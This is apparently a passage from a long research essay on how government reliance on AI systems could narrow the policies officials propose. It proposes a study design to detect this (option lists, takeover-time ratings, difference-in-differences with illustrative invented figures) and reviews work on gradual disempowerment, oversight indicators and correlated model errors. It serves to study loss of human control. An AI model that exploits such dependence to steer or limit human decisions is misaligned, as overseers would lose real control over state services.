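Other evidence suggests that pressure played some part. Officials presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive, and TRT World mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology firms and of concerns in Washington. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis in which two campaign groups found that 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations.

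The change in dates during negotiations is harder to interpret. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission first proposed that the duties should start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The Parliament and the Council of member governments chose fixed dates instead. If late standards were the only reason for postponing the duties, the Commission's version would have been a closer fit. But fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, and they stop a slow standards body from delaying the law indefinitely. The same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so lawmakers were also willing to add restrictions.

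The delay could later affect reliance on AI-run production. Soares reports that systems already on the market when the duties begin need not comply unless somebody changes them significantly. Soares adds that systems meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030 regardless. A ministry could therefore build its work around a system for several years before the rules applied to that system, and replacing it by then might be expensive.

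President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures.

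A binding law would have been a suppressed proposal only if the administration had wanted one, and there is little sign that it did. Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI and, in Basu's account, treats American dominance in the technology as central to his legacy. The accord therefore seems to reflect agreement with the companies more than fear of them, perhaps combined with fear of falling behind China. The companies' promises could be an anticipated reaction to government, since the accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, which they may have had in mind when they signed.

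Texas is a useful contrast because its governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed the AI industry and then acted against some of its investment. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that on 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of data centres and stopped new ones from connecting to the power grid until the audit was complete. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. In September he also halted environmental permits for data centres.

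Abbott's pause suggests that fear of losing investment did not control Texas policy. But he was running for re-election while Republicans and Democrats across the state were fighting data centres, so he also had voters to fear. The pause may also have put little investment at risk. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the head of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the requested load would never come, and that industry leaders praised the audit.

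Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the state resumed environmental permits by 16 November, before the audit was finished, but that there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December legislators had filed several bills to restrict data centres. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their answers to the audit.

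Loudoun County in Virginia is perhaps a harder test, because it already gets a large share of its tax revenue from data centres. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* appeared beside news that the county's board had also voted to pause new applications. But neither pause threatened to shut down the data centres already running, which provide the taxes and the computing.

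State laws on AI itself have passed in milder forms than their first versions. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. He began his veto message by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their use, so he may simply have disagreed with it. A year later he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 also began as a much broader bill on high-risk systems. As with the Polish tax reform, the dilution is easy to see but the reason for it is unclear.

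None of these governments would have lost a service it could not do without. Evidence for the narrower claim would be a proposal that officials dropped because it might have interrupted an AI system their department already relied on.

### Why the limit may be weak

Sceptics can point out that governments already heavily regulate services they depend on and cannot quickly replace. Every modern state needs electricity, yet many set the prices that power companies may charge. Reliance gives a government a reason to control a supplier as well as a reason to avoid disturbing it. A company that stopped pension payments to defeat a law would risk nationalisation and alarm its other government customers.

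Rival suppliers can also make one supplier's threat easy to ignore, as in the table's second row. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. The government did not give way to Anthropic, but the department had up to six months to phase the models out, so replacing a supplier may take closer to 30 weeks than to four even when a rival is ready.

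Competition among suppliers protects a government less when a policy would hurt all of them equally. A government that offended one company could turn to another, but every company would have the same reason to resist a tax on all AI use. Changing supplier also does little about the third channel if rival tools leave out the same options because they were trained on much the same text.

AI might also widen the range of policies governments consider by making the state more capable. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that AI-run administration could raise more tax revenue and provide public services more efficiently. In the 1970s, officials doubted that Britain could administer a wealth tax. If the tax office could cheaply value every house and private company each year, officials would have one less reason to reject the idea. An AI tool could also suggest a tax that officials stopped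 considering long ago.

Suppose the government with ten reforms expects a reaction that would do it 3 units of harm, so it proposes the seven reforms worth 4 to 10. AI then makes three more reforms feasible, worth 5, 6 and 7, which would bring the total to ten. But the two most valuable original reforms would disturb the AI systems the government now relies on, so it drops them. It proposes eight reforms, one more than before. A researcher who counted proposals would conclude that policy space had grown. Overall it may have, but the government would have lost the two reforms it wanted most.

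The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, states might go on using AI as they now use other software, with enough trained people to take over from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not present the loss of control as inevitable either. It lists independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to keep interruption manageable. A government would have to pay for these every year, though, and a finance minister looking for savings might cut them long before anyone proposed a rule that depended on them.

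## A design for detecting a shrinking range of proposals

A researcher who starts looking for suppressed proposals only after a ministry has come to rely on an AI system may find nothing, because she cannot tell what officials would have considered without it. To provide a baseline, a government could record which policies people think are possible before it introduces the system, then follow those policies for years. The design below is new and combines comparison, process tracing and the other methods already described. Some of its parts have published precedents, but nobody has tested the whole design.

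### Existing proposals for measuring disempowerment

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that colleagues were working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They wanted questions concrete enough for experts and forecasters to put probabilities on. He said it was hard to define what it means for a group to "want something and not be able to get it". Many indicators could also be ambiguous. He had suggested a fall in sexually transmitted diseases as a sign that people had become isolated, but better public health would produce the same fall. People would fight over other indicators. For example, if a country tracked the share of national income going to humans, hybrids of people and machines might campaign to count as human.

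Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, propose counting *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can together settle a decision. In a committee of five officials that decides by majority, any three can settle a question, so there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people.

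If an AI tool draws up the options but all five officials keep their seats, the number of officials voting will not change. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and recommend that researchers develop tests for it. According to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

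*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of how power is divided among technology companies, governments and others with a stake in AI. It mentions the power to keep issues off the agenda, but covers only power that one actor exercises over another. Such an index might include a supplier's threat to withdraw from a pension contract. It would probably miss an official who drops a rule because enforcing it would mean switching the pension system off, since nobody has exercised power over her.

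How much AI people use is the easiest thing to count. The personal website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and government. The United States government publishes inventories of its agencies' AI uses, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that large agencies listed an average of 211 each in 2025. But in these inventories, a tool that transcribes meetings and a system that decides benefit claims may each count as one use.

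David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a more basic objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, which is that many proposed measures do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost nothing important, and many will be pleased with how much work it does. Similarly, a ministry that doubles its use of AI may be losing control of its policies, or it may finally be able to estimate the cost of reforms it never had the staff to examine. *Who's in Charge?* also separates disempowerment from deference, since a person can sensibly accept good advice.

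Krueger suggests using interviews to interpret adoption figures. He would also ask people whether they can predict what a system will do and whether they feel disempowered, and test whether they approve AI decisions they ought to reject. Tracking the policy options a government considers avoids part of his objection, because it doesn't measure how much AI the government uses. But the objection still applies if officials consider fewer options because an AI tool has helped them rule out the bad ones.

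### Listing the options early

The government first chooses several policy domains and fixes their boundaries. Some should be about to hand their work to AI systems, and others should not. Suppose it chooses pensions, where an AI system will soon calculate and pay every claim, and building safety, where inspectors will keep doing most of the work. Both depend on the same ministers and budget, so a recession or an election should affect both, though not always equally.

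The choice of domains could bias the comparison. Governments may automate first where they have no plans for reform, because settled rules are easier to automate. In that case, the number of pension options would have fallen even without automation. The researcher should check for parallel trends over several earlier terms.

Three groups then write lists of policies that a government could adopt in each domain. Officials know what is workable. Opposition parties will include policies that ministers dislike, and an outside panel of academics, charities, unions and firms can add some that no party has taken up. Each group writes its list before seeing the others' and without consulting an AI tool. In his own work, Boudreaux similarly sets out his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

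The panel could use the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This makes it harder for a confident member to dominate. *The AI Power Disparity Index* recommends the method for choosing its own indicators, and the Welsh Government's *Measuring and monitoring democratic health* used it to choose indicators of the state of democracy in Wales.

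Governments have also asked officials for lists of options. In the Netherlands, working groups of civil servants have reviewed areas of public spending since the 1980s under a rule that no member can veto an option. The US Congressional Budget Office regularly publishes options for reducing the deficit and estimates what each would save, but does not recommend any.

The groups should write their lists at the start of the last parliamentary term before the AI system arrives, and preferably before anyone has decided to buy it. Lists written at the end of that term would mostly contain what officials had just been working on, so the number of options under examination would fall in every domain as interest moved elsewhere. Each party should also record in a sealed note how much it wants each option. This gives a rough measure of *b* in the model of ten reforms, taken before *c* has had time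 to rise.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a comparable baseline for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = what she could have attained without the adviser − what she can expect to attain with it

The index evaluates both using her initial preferences. If it used her current preferences, a person who had learned to want only what the adviser offered might seem to have lost nothing. An early list gives a similar reference point for a government that has adapted to its AI systems.

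An independent panel updates the list every few years to cover new problems. The researcher should track the new options separately and keep counting the old ones, or a change in the list could look like a change in the government's behaviour. If an option becomes law, the panel replaces it with a further step of the same kind, such as the next rise in the minimum pension.

### Rating reliance by the time people need to take over

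The researcher also needs to estimate how many weeks people would need to take over each domain, as a measure of how heavily it relies on AI. Suppose that running pensions without AI would take 800 trained people. The department has 200 left and can train 20 a week, so it would need (800 − 200) / 20 = 30 weeks. Building safety needs 100 people, has 60 and can train 10 a week, so it would need four weeks.

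The number of people who could really do the work is the hardest figure to get. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) recommends "fire drills", in which people practise doing the work without the AI. In its model, perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never practise and skills are much harder to recover than to lose. The model is theoretical, but a drill would be useful even if the model were wrong. A department that processed one region's pensions by hand for two weeks might find that only 90 of its 200 trained staff remembered how. Its rating would then rise from 30 weeks to about 36.

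*When Not to Automate* (2026) offers a ready-made score for companies deciding which jobs to automate. Half of its recovery score depends on whether a manual backup exists, and half on how long the organisation can tolerate an outage, up to 48 hours. A job with no backup that can stop for only an hour scores about 0.84, while one with a backup that can stop for two days scores 0.15. This scoring would not work well for a state. A backup procedure counts in full even if nobody has used it for ten years, and tolerable outages of four weeks and thirty weeks score the same. The paper also scores the cost of restoring human oversight, but caps this at 500,000 euros, which a national pension service would easily exceed.

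A high rating is not necessarily alarming. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) accepts that delegation can be useful and asks whether dependence is "governable", meaning that people can observe it, that it suits their role, and that they keep the abilities they still need. A pension official doesn't have to calculate every payment herself, but she needs to be able to spot a wrong one, and she could lose that ability while still signing the approvals.

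### Forty options in each domain

For each option, officials record the last stage it reaches (raised, drafted, costed, consulted on, proposed or adopted), when it stops, who stopped it and why. GSDRC's *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a summary of World Bank work from 2005, advises that the domains of empowerment can be general but the variables should be defined locally. These stages can also be general but should be defined locally, since "costed" may mean a one-page estimate in one country and a published study in another.

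Suppose the lists contain 40 options in each domain. The invented figures below show how many options reached each stage in the last term before the pension system arrived and in a later term, after the department had come to rely on it.

| Stage reached | Pensions before | Pensions after | Building safety before | Building safety after | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 30 | 22 | 31 | 30 | −7 |
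| Drafted | 24 | 12 | 25 | 25 | −12 |
| Costed | 19 | 8 | 21 | 20 | −10 |
| Consulted on | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 | −3 |
| Proposed | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Adopted | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

At the costing stage, the difference-in-differences calculation gives

(8 − 19) − (20 − 21) = −11 − (−1) = −10

Building safety lost one option, so pensions would probably have lost about one without the AI system, which leaves ten losses to explain. A researcher who could see only laws would have found a difference of one, which is easy to miss. Costing is a good stage to watch because it usually leaves a dated document and happens before most options are dropped.

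The difference of −10 could be due to chance. If each option's chance of reaching costing were independent of the others' and of the previous term, the standard error would be about 6, and chance alone would produce a difference this large roughly one time in ten. Officials tend to drop related options together, so chance would produce such differences more often than that. With ten pairs of domains showing an average difference of −10, the standard error would fall to about 2. Few states have ten pairs that are similar enough, so researchers might have to combine pairs from several countries.

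### Other reasons for the same number

An election could produce the −10 without any fear of interruption. Suppose the new governing party wants to spend less on pensions but has no strong views on building safety. It drops ten pension options and would have dropped them under the old system too. The list it wrote in opposition helps to check this explanation. If eight of the ten missing options were on that list and the party's sealed note ranked them highly, a lack of interest is a poor explanation for those eight. The party may still have changed its mind in office, or never expected to have to carry out those options.

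Options may also disappear because the new system has solved the problem they addressed. If ten of them were ways to stop late payments, and the system now pays everyone on time, nobody needs to cost them. To check this, the panel should record, before the system arrives, which problem each option addresses and what figure would show that the problem had gone. The panel should do this in advance because, once the options have disappeared, the department has a strong incentive to conclude that it had solved the problems.

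A better-informed rejection is harder to rule out. An AI tool might show officials in an afternoon that an option would cost three times what its supporters believed, so they reject it without a formal costing. The researcher could ask outside analysts to cost a random sample of the missing options without the ministry's tool. If the analysts also find the options wasteful, officials probably rejected them on the merits. If an option looks bad only because the estimate includes 30 weeks of unpaid pensions, officials dropped it because of the reaction they expected. They may have been right to drop it, in which case it was a suppressed proposal outside the policy space.

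Splitting the 40 pension options into two groups gives another check. Suppose 15 would disrupt the AI system or its supplier, for example by requiring an explanation for every refusal, while the other 25, such as a higher pension age, would only require changing a setting.

| Pension options | Number | Costed before | Costed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would disturb the system or its supplier | 15 | 9 | 1 |
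| Would not | 25 | 10 | 7 |

If the new government were simply less interested in pensions, both groups should have shrunk by about the same proportion, leaving roughly four options in each. Instead, the options that would disturb the system almost vanished and most of the others survived. This suggests reliance, but the same split could appear if the payment problem had been solved, because options for repairing the payment process would also disturb the system. The researcher would still need the figures on late payments to tell the two explanations apart.

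She could learn more if the department later built a tested fallback, because frightened officials should return to the missing options sooner than those who had become used to working without them.

### Interviews, archives, prices and manifestos

Yearly interviews would add the reasons that nobody wrote down, if they included the lawyers, analysts and technical staff who stop drafts before ministers see them. Interviewing only ministers would be falsely reassuring, as the vetting inside Canadian ministries suggests. Surveys of how dependent on AI people feel have a similar weakness. *I started with a workplace question* uses such a survey to ask whether cognitive dependency could be an early sign of gradual disempowerment, and says researchers need to test whether people can still challenge an AI's output or finish the task without it.

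Sealed archives would encourage officials to be frank. They could write their reasons in a file that an independent archivist keeps closed to the public for fifteen years. The panel would read the file in confidence and publish only the totals, so the public would have to trust the panel during those years.

Market prices would add little. An AI supplier's share price might fall when ministers announce a liability rule, but the fall would reflect what investors expect the rule to cost the company, not what an interruption would cost the state. If the state owns the system, there is no share price. Stable prices would be as ambiguous as they are after an election.

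Manifestos could even be misleading. Duvenaud predicts, in published highlights of the same interview, that politicians will keep promising human oversight and protection from automation, but that competition will stop any party from delivering. Voters "just won't be able to vote for their policy preferences". If he is right, a researcher who scored manifestos would find no narrowing. The record of stages would show the narrowing, because options would still be raised and perhaps proposed but would rarely become law. If officials anticipate the obstacle, options will disappear earlier, at drafting or costing, as in the pension example. Researchers can therefore use the record to distinguish promises that fail from proposals that officials never make, although it cannot show whether competition caused the failures.

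### Records that governments already keep

Some governments publish parts of this record. The European Commission's impact assessments, which accompany its major proposals, usually include the options officials discarded early and the reasons. But the Commission does not normally publish an assessment for a proposal that it abandons. Britain's Treasury tells officials to begin with a long list of options and cut it to a short one, so some files should contain both lists.

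Twice a year, the Unified Agenda lists the regulations that US federal agencies are working on and the stage each has reached. It also marks the ones agencies have withdrawn, so a researcher can follow a regulation from one edition to the next. The Agenda omits ideas that agencies rejected before listing them, but a researcher could still combine it with the inventories of AI uses to check whether agencies list fewer new rules on a subject after they automate work on it.

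Records from legislative drafting offices could fill some of the gap. A ministry that wants a bill sends instructions to the drafters, so a log of these instructions would show when work on a bill started and when the ministry stopped it. Most offices keep such information confidential, but an annual count by subject, without titles, might be enough for the comparison and easier for a government to accept.

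New York City's *Democratic quality indicators* may be the closest precedent for proposals that citizens submit. They include the percentage of proposals that the city accepts, the share of results that come from citizens' proposals, and a measure of traceability. A high acceptance rate can be misleading, though, because residents may submit only what they think the city will accept. The monitor avoids this problem by starting with a list that the government did not choose.

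### How officials and AI tools could defeat it

In 2025 Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, posted a list of research projects that includes a set of indicators for disempowerment. He warns that governments may have an incentive to reduce human influence, and that people may try to improve the indicators rather than what they measure. A minister embarrassed by the result of −10 could order quick costings of twelve pension options she does not intend to pursue. The later count would rise from 8 to 20 and the result to (20 − 19) − (20 − 21) = 2, suggesting that the government had grown bolder. The panel could make this harder by tracking 80 options and keeping secret which 40 it counts. It could also check whether the costings were thorough.

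Officials may also stop recording their reasons once somebody counts them, or record a harmless one, such as "not a priority". The panel could track the share of stopped options with no specific reason. If it rose from 10 to 50 per cent in pensions and stayed at 10 per cent in building safety, something would have changed in the pensions department, perhaps because officials were afraid or because a manager disliked paperwork. Sealing the files reduces the problem, but officials who expect a leak will still be careful.

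A monitor would have more trouble with AI tools that help to write the list. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister and has used ChatGPT to translate and analyse European Union law for its bid to join. The Swedish prime minister has asked ChatGPT for second opinions. The *Roundup* expects small countries to go furthest, because they have fewer people to choose from. They would also have fewer people for an independent panel. If panel members renewing the list in ten years consult the same model as the ministry, both lists will omit any option the model leaves out, and the monitor will report that no options have disappeared.

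The original lists give some protection because they already exist. For the renewals, half the panel could work without AI so that the researcher could compare the two halves' options. She could also adapt Krueger's test for overseers who approve everything. She would remove an obvious option, such as raising contributions, from an AI tool's list, give the list to officials, and see how many noticed. If 16 of 20 noticed in the first year and only 5 did six years later, the officials would have become worse at spotting what a tool omits.

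A reader of Krueger's post points out in a comment that such tests mostly catch the failures testers expect. Overseers can also see a mistake and say nothing because they worry about liability, or report it to an institution that responds slowly. In the test with the missing option, an official might notice the gap and keep quiet because his manager likes the tool. He would be anticipating a reaction, and the researcher would wrongly record that he had not noticed. She could ask officials to answer anonymously, so that they would at least not have to worry about how their managers would react.

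Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. These figures would be available every month, whereas the monitor needs two parliamentary terms. A falling override rate is ambiguous in the way Krueger describes, since officials may be deferring to a tool that has improved. Still, the panel could use it to decide where to hold the next fire drill.

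The delay matters because people may lose the ability to take over before the count shows anything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about military systems, where a gradual loss of control might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. It presents studies over time as a possible way to detect the loss before the worst effects. With four-year terms, the pension comparison would take at least eight years. Counting the options drafted each year would give an earlier warning, but the yearly numbers would be small and often change by chance. After a failed fire drill, a government could reasonably train more staff without waiting to learn whether any option had disappeared.

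## When every jurisdiction depends on the same AI systems

The monitor compares pensions, which an AI system runs, with building safety, which people still run. A researcher would also like to compare countries, because some peculiarity of one country's pensions department could explain the result there. To do so, she needs some countries that depend on AI systems much less than others. If all countries come to depend on AI equally, she cannot separate its effect on what governments propose from the effect of a worldwide change in politics.

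### Equal dependence and the year effect

Researchers who follow many countries over time often use a model like this:

reforms costed = country effect + year effect + β × dependence + chance

Dependence is 0 when people could take over every state service at once and 1 when no service would work without AI. β is the effect of moving from 0 to 1. The country effect captures permanent differences between countries, such as their constitutions, and the year effect captures changes that affect every country at once, such as a world recession.

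Suppose every government estimates the cost of 20 reforms in one year and 12 ten years later, while dependence on the same AI systems rises from 0 to 0.8 in every country. Very different explanations fit these figures exactly.

| What happened | β | Change in year effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence removed all eight reforms | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| Governments everywhere lost interest in reform | 0 | −8 | −8 |
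| Dependence made governments bolder, but interest fell sharply | +5 | −12 | −8 |

Adding more countries would not help, because dependence would have risen by 0.8 in each of them too. Fixed differences in dependence between countries would not help either, because the country effect absorbs them. To estimate β, the researcher needs dependence to grow by different amounts in different countries.

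Perfect equality is unlikely, so she will probably lose only part of her baseline. The uncertainty of her estimate is roughly

standard error of β = σ / (*s* × √*n*)

where σ is the chance variation in reforms, *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of dependence between countries after removing country and year averages, and *n* is the number of observations. With σ = 3, *s* = 0.30 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 3 / (0.30 × 10) = 1, and an effect of −10 would be unmistakable. If the spread falls to 0.03, the standard error rises to 10, and she could not tell the same effect from zero. She would need 10,000 observations to get back to a standard error of 1, because the number required grows with the square of the lost spread: (0.30 / 0.03)² = 100 times as many. The world has about 200 countries. Watching each for fifty years would not be as good as having 10,000 countries, since a government's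 plans one year resemble its plans the year before.

Errors in measuring dependence also matter more as countries become more alike. If her figure for each country is typically wrong by 0.05, the errors shrink the estimated effect by about 3 per cent when the spread is 0.30. When the spread is 0.03, they shrink it by about three-quarters, so a true effect of −10 would appear as roughly −2.6.

### Countries that copy and affect one another

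In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in 350 cultures, which he thought showed a general sequence of social evolution. Francis Galton objected that some cultures might have borrowed their customs from others or inherited them from a common ancestor. In that case Tylor would have had fewer than 350 independent pieces of evidence. Social scientists still call this *Galton's problem*.

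Governments borrow from one another too. If any two of *n* countries have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent countries. With 30 countries and a correlation of 0.2, that is 30 / 6.8, or about four. Copying can also bias the estimate. A ministry that buys its neighbour's pension system may hire the same consultants and take over their shorter list of feasible reforms. Dependence and a narrower list would then arrive together, even if no official feared an interruption.

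Researchers can sometimes learn from borrowing between jurisdictions by tracing it. New Zealand waited for the ruling on Australia's tobacco law, which would have spoiled a simple comparison of the two countries but was also good evidence that a legal claim in one country can delay regulation in another.

A country that avoids AI entirely can still fail to be an untreated case, because dependence in other countries can change what it is able to do. Suppose the countries that rely on AI drop eight reforms each. Their neighbour still uses clerks to pay pensions, but its firms now compete with cheaper AI-run firms abroad, and its ministers drop two reforms for fear of burdening domestic firms. Comparing them gives −8 − (−2) = −6, which understates the effect of dependence. As with capital controls, the comparison would overstate the effect if companies moved to the neighbour and made its ministers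 bolder.

### Algorithmic monoculture and shared errors

If officials everywhere consult the same AI tools, their lists of options may also become more alike. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, and first studied it mainly in hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate case by case. When firms judge candidates separately, a good candidate whom one firm underrates may impress another, but if they share an algorithm that underrates her, every firm will underrate her. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked whether sharing algorithms would lead to the same people being rejected everywhere, and suggested that systems built from the same components would tend to produce the same outcomes.

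Later theory is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the danger there is not grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reports simulations in which a shared system that pooled many algorithms did better than firms using separate ones. Governments might therefore get better advice from a shared system, but researchers would still have no country that received different advice to use as a comparison.

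Different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. But random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably choose the same ones too.

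Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of any such correlation is mechanical. Two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong by the same amount every time. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after the launch of ChatGPT and found none, but the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

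Consulting many models may add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates. By the formula for copying countries, 30 such answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Because there were only 17 such problems, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

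Other results suggest that some combinations of models share fewer errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to judge which of two answers was better. Errors were about as correlated between the leading companies' models (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between the leading companies' models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two most accurate models, Claude and Gemini, had nearly unrelated errors (0.12), while eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Kim and colleagues found the reverse for accurate models, so how much models' errors overlap seems to depend on the task.

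### Direct tests of policy advice

Models that make the same errors may still give different policy advice, because only questions with a right answer can reveal errors, and there is no single right list of possible reforms. For example, two models could make the same arithmetic mistakes and recommend different budgets.

Studies of open-ended writing are closer to the question, but their baselines have been a problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to the same open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that any two answers to one prompt will resemble each other. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still counted as convergent by the original threshold. Some excess similarity remained,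 but the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) included human answers and found that different models agreed with each other more than different people did in 12 of 13 languages, all except Basque.

The most direct evidence on policy comes from *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which asked GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide a national social budget among twelve areas, six times each for Spain and for Germany. All four gave pensions much less than European states do, and housing more. For Spain, they gave pensions an average of 15 per cent, against a reference figure of 40 to 45 per cent, and housing about 9 per cent, against 2 per cent. The reference figures use a narrower definition of social spending than the models' twelve areas, which included education and the environment,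 so the models had to give pensions a smaller share. The prompt for Spain also mentioned a housing crisis.

The models still disagreed widely. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent of the budget, DeepSeek 16.4 and GPT-4o 7.9. On a budget of 390 billion dollars, the difference between Claude and GPT-4o is about 69 billion. Claude's and DeepSeek's budgets had a correlation of 0.99, so they favoured the same items, but as with scores for manifestos, a high correlation does not show that the amounts were close.

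Results on nuclear policy are similarly mixed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. At least 99 per cent of each model's answers opposed a state seeking nuclear weapons, whichever country the model was advising. But 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on how far to escalate a crisis, and the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. Individual models were also often inconsistent, with all five runs of the same escalation prompt agreeing only 43 per cent of the time.

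*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) also found broad agreement about alliances and disagreement about the use of force. In *Left Leaning Models* (2025), five models scored a proposed fiscal stimulus from 0 to 100. All reacted most to unemployment, but their average scores differed substantially.

These tests gave the models a fixed set of choices, so they cannot detect an option that every model would have left out. Jensen and colleagues came closest to detecting one when they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. On arms control questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had omitted. A better test would ask several models an open question, such as how to raise 400 million a year, and compare their lists with one that people had written independently. Neither Jensen and colleagues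 nor Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán collected people's answers to the questions they gave the models.

### Who supplies the systems

No public source seems to measure how heavily each state relies on each AI supplier, but the markets are concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 63 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

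Governments often buy AI from the same few companies. Britain's Consult and Parlex belong to a set of tools that ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025. Albania built Diella with Microsoft, on an OpenAI model. These examples do not show that either government would struggle to switch.

A state can protect itself by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer cannot withdraw it. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, and Swiss public institutions released their own, Apertus, in 2025. They trained it on Nvidia chips, so the Swiss might still need a foreign supplier to build its successor. A domestic model may also give advice better suited to local conditions. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 gave more feasible recommendations on Chinese social security than GPT-4o did. But the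 Spanish budgets suggest that a government that moves from Claude to DeepSeek to secure its supply may not get very different priorities.

### Substitutes for an untouched country

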